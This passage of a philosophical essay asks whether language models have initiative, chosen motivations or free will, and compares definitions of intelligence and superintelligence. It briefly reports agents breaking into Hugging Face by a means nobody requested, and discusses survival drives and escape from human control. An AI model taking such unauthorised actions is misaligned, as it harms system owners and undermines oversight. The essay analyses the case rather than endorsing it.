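A chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, argued in 2018 that we should therefore see a machine's actions as part of a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what it does. List answers that a system could have free will only while it is active, and he compares such a system to a hibernating animal.

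The complaint that language models don't start actions unprompted fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs in a loop. After a single request, an agent may take hundreds of actions, each in response to the result of the last. A timer could also call a model every hour and give it only the time and the model's own notes.

Like language models, people don't act without input. They eat when they are hungry and change their plans after a remark at lunch. It is more useful to ask how much of an action the input determines. "Book the 11:30 train to Lyon" determines nearly all of it, while "make my company more profitable" leaves almost everything open. List likewise treats initiative as a matter of degree that depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. His example is a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined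 in advance.

### Goals that came from training

A language model gets whatever goals it has from training and doesn't choose them. People don't choose to like sugar or fear heights either, and they get many of their other motives from parents and schools.

One difference is that developers have intentions and evolution has none. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, built a well-known argument from cases of deliberate control. He imagines neuroscientists who control a man's thinking so that he decides, for selfish reasons, to commit murder. Most people would say the man isn't free. Pereboom then changes the story in stages. In a later version, strict training in childhood made the man selfish, and in the last he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Compatibilists have to say at which stage he became free, or accept that he was free all along. Anyone who thinks training takes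 away a model's freedom but upbringing leaves a child free faces the same problem.

A critic might answer that people can change the motives they grew up with. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his account of free will on this ability. His example was an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, and whose will isn't free because he takes the drug anyway. A smoker who dislikes his habit sometimes manages to quit. A language model can write that it would like to flatter people less, but it can't change its own weights. A model running as an agent can at least store a note not to flatter and read it before every reply, which resembles a smoker throwing away his cigarettes.

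A more serious complaint is that a chatbot's goals don't fit together. According to an essay in Aeon, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that people's needs unify their goals and projects into a structured framework. A chatbot may help one user lose weight while helping another sell more doughnuts. It has a general tendency to help, but nothing like a life in which it would have to choose between those goals.

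### Copying and rerunning

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed distinguishing people from language models by whether they can be copied and rerun, rather than by where their goals come from. Anyone who has a model's weights can save its exact state, run a copy to find out what it will do, and then start again from the same point, which nobody can do with a person. His 2013 essay "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" suggests that free will may have something to do with being impossible to predict, even with the best possible technology. In a 2024 talk, he applied this idea to AI, saying that a user who dislikes a model's poem can ask for another from the same distribution, whereas people are fragile and get only one chance at each decision.

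Aaronson also suggested that physics might make it impossible to copy a person. Under a theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details in the brain affect a person's decisions, a copy without them would sometimes decide differently. He presented this as speculation, and nobody knows whether a copy accurate down to the connections between neurons would be good enough.

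It isn't clear why being copied should make a choice less free. Suppose someone secretly scanned a woman the night before she decided to emigrate, ran the copy ten years later, and found that it made the same decision. That wouldn't change what happened when she made up her mind. Prediction alone doesn't threaten freedom either. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict he will order something else, but the choice is still his.

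Aaronson's point about having only one chance applies better to poems than to actions. An engineer can rerun an agent, but rerunning it doesn't unsend the emails it has already sent. Deutsch makes a related point in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that running a copy of itself would be expensive for a future thinking machine, because the two would have to share possessions, including the hardware.

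Copying makes it harder to say who is choosing. When a thousand users talk to the same model at once, we could count the weights, the running program, or each conversation as the agent. *Tools, agents and sycophantic things*, a post on LessWrong, treats the single conversation as the agent. An agent defined this way is short-lived, but it is the only one of the three candidates that responds to what one particular user has said.

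### Choosing what to want

In Deutsch's view, a program that truly thinks must be able to choose its motivations. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", meaning the history of what each person has chosen to care about. The physics doesn't matter to him. He assumes that such a program could be deterministic, and says that if it used random numbers, numbers from a formula would serve just as well.

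His example in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* is chess. A chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, and he says every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more closely to promising moves. A general intelligence could also learn to win, but it could instead refuse to play, aim for the most interesting position rather than the winning one, or invent a new game.

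Deutsch concludes that developers can't produce such a mind by defining a goal and training a program to meet it. He illustrates this with a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and tests pupils on it at the end of term. A pupil who does well is doing what the school wants.

This shows that disobeying for a reward isn't real disobedience, but not that training for one purpose can't produce an ability to choose others. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception or become monks. In Deutsch's own account of human evolution, selection for imitation also produced minds that could create. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved because they helped preserve culture through imitation, and that for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone used the same ability to invent anything. Deutsch would answer that imitating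 a complex action requires understanding what it is for, which he says no present-day AI can do. The dispute is over whether training on human text requires any such understanding, and the school doesn't help to decide it.

He also says that, without running a thinking program, nobody could prove from its starting state what it will never think. But some very simple programs, which don't choose anything, are also unpredictable in this way.

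Chosen motivations seem hard to test for, but Deutsch has agreed to Altman's test, in which a future model solves quantum gravity (the problem of combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and explains why it chose that problem. He can accept this and still reject training towards a test, because he thinks we will recognise a general intelligence when we meet one.

The part about explaining the choice is weaker than it looks, because a current model will readily explain why it finds quantum gravity fascinating, and the explanation may have nothing to do with what caused its output. People don't report their own motives reliably either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position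 when asked for a reason. A record of what the model received and did before it settled on the problem would be better evidence than its explanation. By that standard the Navier–Stokes proof fails Altman's test, because OpenAI's researchers picked the problem.

### A lasting state and a standing goal

Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, requires less of an agent than Deutsch does. He thinks an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, a lasting state in which to pursue its objectives, and a way to bring the world closer to how it wants the world to be. A language model has frozen weights instead of a reward signal, and exists only in brief instances. He writes that Claude "happily dies billions of times a day". He has what he calls a strong hunch that real agents work by active inference, a theory that organisms act to make what they sense match what they predict.

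An agent with tools can act on the world, and one that stores notes has a lasting state of a kind. It is less clear whether it matters that the model's weights are frozen. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he went on doing crosswords and deciding what to say in conversation for another 55 years. So a person can make choices without remembering yesterday. But Molaison kept his likes and dislikes from one conversation to the next without anyone writing them down, and these are closer than memories of events to what Meadows means by a standing reward signal. An agent's developers can put the same goal in every prompt, though the agent will drop it if they take it out.

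Meadows printed several replies from his readers:

- One wrote that an AI that imitates an agent well enough is as dangerous as a real one, whether or not the goals are its own. Meadows answered that this may be possible in principle, but so is a smashed coffee cup putting itself back together.
- Another wrote that the language model may have no stake in anything, but that an agent trained by reinforcement learning "wants" to maximise its reward.
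- Others argued that an agent needs no instinct for survival. If it wants paperclips, it will work out that it can make more of them by staying in existence. Meadows accepts this for real agents and denies that language models will become agents.

The reader who wrote about imitation has the stronger argument about what such systems will do. Meadows wrote when agents completed hour-long tasks only about half the time and had trouble ordering a burrito. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes pursued one goal for 88 hours, and the proof doesn't depend on whether the goal was really theirs.

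### What agents do without a task

Researchers can test for initiative by giving an agent nothing to do. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). An agent's loop usually stops when the model finishes its answer, but his program passed the model's closing note back to it and started another cycle. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who replied but never started a conversation. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

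None of the 18 agents stayed idle. Seven set themselves projects, four ran experiments on themselves and seven philosophised about their own nature. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, which inspired an existing method for finding good routes through a network. It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to the method to mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by reading the code. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes about itself instead, and decided to predict only the type of action next time. One built on Claude Opus 4.1 connected the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after every plank is replaced with Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent conceded that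 it tended to prefer elegant links over rigorous ones.

The o3 agent chose its own subject, since nobody had mentioned ants. But the idea of exploring came from Szeider, who told the agents in the prompt that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and must choose what to explore. He also described them as existing in cycles, which may have encouraged them to philosophize.

The same model often behaved the same way in each run. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus produced philosophy. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably come from training. He ran each model only three times, and he used settings that make models output their most probable words, which would make them more consistent. Even with these settings, Grok 4 did something different in each run.

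No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after the session ended. This doesn't fit well with the idea that any goal leads to an interest in survival, but the agents had few ways to protect themselves and no one threatened to shut them down.

Szeider also had each model rate the agent in each record for conscious experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (human level). GPT-5 gave its own records 1, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. Ratings of some records ranged from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated them. What a model writes about its inner life is therefore poor evidence of consciousness, and probably of its motives too.

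When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model, given a choice of tasks, consistently avoided harmful ones and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. When two copies of the model talked to each other with no set topic, they nearly always drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes. In *Utility Engineering*, also from 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed models many pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred in each. Larger models gave answers more consistent with a single scale of values.

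A stable preference functions partly like a desire, so these results support List's first condition. They are weaker evidence of initiative, because choosing from options someone else provides doesn't require starting an action unprompted. The drift into spiritual talk is more interesting, since no one suggested it and Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model to do this.

### New goals and new means

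In 2026 agents also did things during their work that nobody had asked for, and the best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face. LeCun commented that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. Both can be true, because a request can set the goal without specifying the means. If a student's parents tell her to pass an exam and she steals the answers, she has found a new means to their goal, whereas walking out to join a ship's crew would show that she had a new goal.

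If LeCun is right about Hugging Face, the agents there resembled the thief. Finding a means nobody had thought of takes some initiative and can do as much harm as a new goal, but it isn't the choice of motivations that Deutsch asks for. Szeider's ant project comes closer, although it still followed an instruction to explore.

Means can turn into goals. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that people first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself. One of Meadows's readers suggested that reinforcement learning could work similarly, because rewarding a behaviour often enough creates a motive for it. If a model kept collecting information it had no use for, that would be a reason to think it had acquired a goal its developers never intended.

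### Whether intelligence needs free will

Sceptics about free will believe that no human being has it. They don't conclude that Einstein was unintelligent, and they can still say that one child is quicker at algebra than another. If they are right about free will, intelligence can't depend on the kind they deny, unless no one is intelligent.

Compatibilist free will has more to do with intelligence. Someone who could never consider two options and act on the better one would fail at most problems. But an agent also comes closest to having this kind of free will, since it can compare two trains and pick the one that arrives in time.

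Choosing one's own motivations seems to be separate from intelligence. A prisoner forced to break codes hasn't chosen his problem, but solving it takes as much intelligence as it would if he were free. For similar reasons, Chen and his colleagues deny in their *Nature* comment that autonomy is part of intelligence. The Aeon essay also separates intelligence from consciousness and personhood, even though its author agrees with Kant and Hegel that freedom is what makes human beings unique.

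Deutsch's best reason for connecting the two is that a thinker with a fixed goal will miss discoveries that require a different one. Lobachevsky and Bolyai arrived at their new geometry by giving up the attempt to prove Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. A system that could only look for the proof would have missed it. But an instruction to find out whatever it could about parallel lines would have been enough, because an agent can change its plans under such a broad instruction without having chosen the subject.

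## What intelligence and superintelligence mean

Whether a system must choose its own subject to count as intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked that there seem to be almost as many definitions as experts asked to give one. Some definitions treat intelligence as all or nothing. Others measure it on a scale, so a system that lacks an ability gets a lower score but may still be intelligent.

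### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". He wrote that if ordinary usage decided the matter, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman by their typed answers, without seeing either of them. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people use now, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

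Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested GPT-4.5 in five-minute conversations, having told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time.

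The Turing test requires only conversation that a judge can't distinguish from a person's. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player answers that it never could write poetry, which is a good answer because many people would say the same. In another, the player waits about 30 seconds and then gets an addition wrong. To pass, a machine may therefore have to hide what it does better than people. Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail, so failing the test doesn't show that a machine can't think.

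### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any system. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduced what psychologists' definitions had in common to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In their set-up, the agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent doesn't know the rules in advance. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and switch to guessing none or two.

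The exact definition adds up how well the agent does everywhere:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, which means whatever turns the history so far into the next action.
- μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
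- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's scheme for predicting data.

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 10 and 13 bits. The simpler one would count eight times as much as the other, so we can use weights of 8 and 1. An agent that expects rewards of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other would score 8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 7.3. An agent that expects 0.5 and 1.0 would score only 8 × 0.5 + 1.0 = 5, although its unweighted average reward is higher.

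Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple hypotheses. They point out that intelligence tests reward the same preference. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. An agent's score depends heavily on how the environments are weighted, and which ones count as simple, and so get more weight, depends on the programming language. Hutter himself proved with Jan Leike in 2015 that, with a suitable choice of language, any agent that a computer can run can get close to the top score.

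As with Solomonoff's scheme, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) accept that this makes a practical test hard to build, and they offer an approximate one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

The formula places no limits on how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a language model in a loop and to a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter also object to definitions of intelligence that rely on imagination, creativity or consciousness, because these only replace one undefined word with another.

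### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. For each task, his formula comes down to

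$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution's information that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time the system receives it. Generalisation difficulty is 0 if the simplest program that does best in training also does well enough in the test. It rises towards 1 as the test requires more that the training didn't require.

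Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 60% of the time. Both start with 0.2 of the information they need, and each practice game provides another 0.08. The first program needs ten games, while the second, which learns less from each, needs a hundred. Their experience is therefore 0.8 and 8, and adding the initial 0.2 gives denominators of 1.0 and 8.2. Since everything else is equal, the first program scores about eight times as high, though both would get the same result on a test of playing strength.

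This fits ordinary usage in one respect. As *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, people call children gifted for learning fast, not for knowing many facts. But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to such efficiency, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

Chollet's measure is also hard to apply to language models, because it isn't clear whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience. Prior knowledge can't exceed 1 on his scale, but experience has no upper limit. A model that works out an ARC rule from three examples is a fast learner if pretraining is prior knowledge, but it may be a very slow one if its trillions of training tokens count as experience. The same question arises about what evolution built into people, though Chollet argues that DNA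 could carry only a limited amount of such knowledge.

### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general intelligence in an AI as the ability to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, taken from a theory that psychologists developed by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Gary Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

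| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Induction accounts for four of the ten points for reasoning. GPT-4 got none of them and GPT-5 got two. In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores for only these two models, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do.

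A low total doesn't show that someone is unintelligent. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing and speech. Henry Molaison would have lost most of the points for storing long-term memories, yet he scored above average on an IQ test after his operation. The profile is more useful for showing where a system differs from people than for deciding whether it is intelligent.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), a framework for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities. Legg co-wrote it, although his earlier definition with Hutter made no reference to people.

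### What each definition requires

Deutsch's definition is the most demanding. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for universal explainers, which are minds that can understand anything that can be understood and choose their own motivations. In his talk with Siskin, he says that artificial universal explainers would be people and that restricting their thinking would be slavery.

| Definition | Finding rules | Creativity | Free will |
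|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Not by name. A judge may set a number puzzle but doesn't have to. | No. The player may decline to write a poem, as many people would. | No. The machine only has to talk like someone who has it. |
| Reward across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Yes. The agent has to learn how unfamiliar environments work. | Not by name. A new idea counts only if it brings reward. | No. The environment determines what earns reward. |
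| Efficiency at acquiring skills (Chollet) | Yes. The test differs from the training, so the system must generalise. | Partly. Solutions must be new to the system, but not to the world. | No. Someone else can set every task. |
| Ability profile (Hendrycks) | Yes. Four points are for induction. | Partly. Listing many ideas and alternative solutions earns points. | No. A tester sets the tasks. |
| Universal explainer (Deutsch) | Yes, but by guessing and criticising explanations, since he denies that induction exists. | Yes. Creating explanations is what makes a mind universal. | Yes, in the sense of choosing its motivations. |

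*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's definition of intelligence and those based on human mental tests don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. This gap underlies the entries on free will. A critic could add initiative as a requirement to either kind of definition without contradicting it, but would need a reason.

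Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first practical intelligence test, included initiative in his description of intelligence, alongside judgment, good sense and adapting to circumstances. A later statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter also quote, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas and learning. It includes neither initiative nor creativity, though the list isn't presented as complete.

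### Definitions of superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In another passage, reprinted on organism.earth, he wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. To meet his definition, a machine would have to surpass people in imagination too.

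The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is slightly weaker. A superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, because it is better than people in only one domain. Bostrom distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
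- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind.

Companies have used the word "superintelligence" more loosely. In June 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the next month Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that would help them with their own goals. Microsoft described a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence", which would be superhuman in only one field.

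A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 differs from Bostrom's definition in two ways. It covers systems that merely match people across most tasks, but it requires them to operate on their own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives and to have the potential to change themselves in ways that could escape human control. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it would therefore exclude a system that only answered questions.

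| Definition | Finding rules | Creativity | Free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Yes. Science is an intellectual activity. | Yes, in its results, since composing and inventing are intellectual activities. | No. It could do all of this on request. |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Yes. Science is among the domains of interest. | Yes, in its results, for the same reason. | No. A machine that only answers questions could qualify. |
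| Personal or medical superintelligence (companies) | Only as far as the product needs it. | Only as far as the product needs it. | No. Users supply the goals or the cases. |
| Superintelligence (Senate bill) | Yes. The system must match people at learning and reasoning. | Not by name. | Partly. It must work on its own, but needn't choose its objectives. |

People use "AGI" loosely too. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that OpenAI renamed its product division "AGI Deployment" in 2026 and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI was "already in the room". Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that anyone may call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, but that definitions exist to pick out important concepts. Under one definition he considers, employers would have to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job before it counted as AGI, and he thought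 that AI clearly hadn't reached that point. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently.

### Whether a mind could be beyond human understanding

Deutsch denies that a quality superintelligence is possible. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand things that people can't, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch gives his reasons for rejecting this:

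1. A brain is a general-purpose computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program.
2. So another mind's hardware can be better only in speed or memory, and people could add both to their own brains with the same technology.
3. Special hardware for a particular kind of thought would make no difference. It would still only compute which signals to send, so an artificial device could do the same job for someone who lacked it.
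4. People can create explanations, and this ability isn't limited to particular subjects.
5. So no other mind can have ideas that people are inherently unable to understand.

The first three lines are about hardware and don't establish the fourth. An old laptop with enough added memory is also a general-purpose computer, but it doesn't understand the programs it runs. Deutsch himself thinks an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it, although apes don't create explanations. So the argument depends on whether the software in human minds is universal, and the main evidence for that is how much people have already explained. That evidence is weak, because if there were ideas that nobody could grasp, people might not know those ideas existed.

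Chollet takes the opposite view. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which allows people to swim and climb mountains but not to live on Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but very bad at finding the longest one. They handle two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all.

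Deutsch can answer that these are limits on what people can do in their heads. Someone who can't picture a four-dimensional cube can still prove that it has 16 corners, and someone who can't see the longest route can write a program to look for it. Chollet anticipates this answer and argues that tools and cooperation extend human abilities only step by step, which falls short of universality. His examples show that human minds are specialised, but not that there is anything people could never understand.

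### Differences between people

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch for the podcast, objected that people seem to differ in what they can understand. He cited a literacy survey in which between 21% and 24% of American adults were at the lowest level and couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked how all people could be universal explainers if these adults couldn't explain quantum computing.

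Deutsch replied that damaged hardware can't explain a proportion that large, so the cause must be what he calls software, which includes people's knowledge, culture and interests. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never be motivated enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. The survey gives him some support, since about a quarter of the people at its lowest level were immigrants who may still have been learning English.

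Patel then turned to identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about the same as for one person taking the test on two different days. If intelligence depended on culture and choice, he argued, separated twins should differ more. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some trait that leads adults to treat them alike, perhaps without realizing it. That is possible, but as Patel pointed out, nobody has identified the trait, and different families would all have to respond to it similarly.

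Patel's evidence suggests that people differ, partly from birth, in how easily they learn. It doesn't show that anyone would fail to understand quantum computing if they had unlimited time, good teaching and extra memory. But if Deutsch's claim depends on those conditions, it is compatible with very large differences in practice. For example, a person who would need 300 years to understand a theory will never understand it, even if they could in principle.

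### A mind that only thinks faster

Meadows, of Deep Dish, agrees with Deutsch that no knowledge is permanently out of people's reach, so he calls superintelligence "incoherent". He concedes that thinking extremely fast would be a big advantage.

He made the concession after a debate with the hosts of the podcast Increments. One host, Vaden, argued that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that experiments delay fast and slow thinkers alike. Someone who wants to find out why people sleep, for instance, has to recruit volunteers and build equipment, however quickly they come up with hypotheses. The other host, Ben Chugg, replied that people do most of their creative thinking in their heads, at "the speed of meat".

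Meadows sided with Chugg. If knowledge grows by guessing and criticising, as Popper held, then much of the work is thinking, and a machine that had read every book could do a lot of that thinking before needing another experiment. So although Meadows rejects the word "superintelligence", he accepts the main advantage of what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence.

A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Someone who could follow every step of its reasoning would still fall about a year behind each working day. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and so far engineers know how to speed up computers but not brains.

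## Whether lacking these abilities means not being intelligent

Even if language models lack one of the three abilities, critics still have to show that anything intelligent has that ability before they can conclude that the models aren't intelligent. They can't show this just by defining intelligence to require the ability, because their opponents can choose another definition. But a clear case of an intelligent person without the ability would count against the critics on almost any definition.

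### People who lack an ability

After his brain operation, Henry Molaison couldn't have learned a new law of physics on Monday and used it on Tuesday, yet he was plainly intelligent. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He doesn't think such memory deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent. If he is right, a model's fixed weights don't show that it lacks intelligence.

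A critic can answer that Molaison had already learned a great deal by the time of his operation at 27. But a language model has also learned a great deal by the time its weights are fixed, and it can still work out a rule within a single conversation. Still, few people would call a man intelligent if he had never inferred a general rule from anything and touched a hot stove every day without expecting it to burn him. So intelligence plausibly requires induction, but induction is also the ability that models most clearly have, since they have worked out made-up rules that no training text contained.

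Most people never have an idea that nobody has had before, so intelligence can't require that kind of creativity. It may require ideas that are new to the person who has them, such as a cook's substitute for a missing ingredient. But GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that models have modest ideas of this kind too. The argument from creativity looks convincing only if we hold models to a higher standard of creativity, something like Einstein's, than we apply to people.

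Deutsch avoids this shift in meaning, because he thinks that every person can create new explanations and that no current program can. But he defines general intelligence by this ability, so when he says that models lack general intelligence, he is only repeating that they can't create new explanations.

Intelligence doesn't seem to require free will either, because people would be no less intelligent if nobody had it. In the same discussion, Will Conner suggests a weaker requirement, that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations. An agent does this in a small way if its train is cancelled and it starts looking for a bus. If Conner means goals that serve no earlier request, he needs to explain why a prisoner who breaks codes under orders still seems intelligent.

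### One standard for people and models

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also argue from cases. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Since no person has mastered every field, they don't require a model to do so. They use people as their standard example of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as an example of something that lacks it. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have already provided.

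They answer several objections by imagining someone who lacks the ability in question:

- **Starting things unprompted.** The Oracle of Delphi gave answers only when someone asked.
- **Having a body.** People would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever communicated by radio.
- **Learning quickly.** Someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one.
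- **Not making things up.** People also have false memories and assert them confidently.

Conner thinks the answer about the Oracle needs much more argument. The Oracle is also a loaded example because the Greeks believed a god was speaking, and the example of the prisoner makes the same point without a god. Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then calls it biased to require a human ability such as controlling a body.

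The chess example is the weakest. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, the one who learned chess faster would probably do better. Chollet's definition of intelligence measures that difference.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complains that models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter compares the *Nature* claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, seeing that it moves like a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. The comparison fits Astra less well than it would fit a system that could only follow a path fixed in advance, because Astra changed its plans when a game didn't behave as it had predicted.

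### Building a system to pass the test

Salvaggio objects that the evidence for language models' intelligence is circular. When Turing suggested conversation as a test, no machine could hold one. Engineers now train models on human writing until the output looks like the work of someone who thinks. Salvaggio says they have designed a system to deceive functionalists, who judge a mind by what it does. He argues that we can't use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. If a model passes the bar exam, he would say only that it behaves as if it knows the law.

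He is right about tests that depend on an impression. If raters reward a model for sounding kind, its kind tone is poor evidence that it cares about anyone. A school also learns little by testing pupils on the same questions it drilled them on. But schools also prepare pupils for exams with new questions, and those results are informative because a pupil who has only memorised answers will fail. Likewise, even if OpenAI trained a model on mathematics, it couldn't train it on a proof of the Navier–Stokes result that nobody had found.

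Salvaggio accepts something similar for programming, where code either runs or doesn't. So his charge weakens the conversational evidence in the *Nature* comment more than it weakens results that someone can check independently. He also asks how a model could write about police brutality as if it had felt a baton in its back. That is a good reason to doubt that a model can speak from experience, but a historian who has never been beaten can't speak from experience of it either.

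### Gold, pyrite and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three objections to the definition in the *Nature* comment:

1. It is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence.
2. It is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite, or fool's gold. In the same way, Feser says, a definition that calls a chess program narrowly intelligent can't separate intelligence from imitation.
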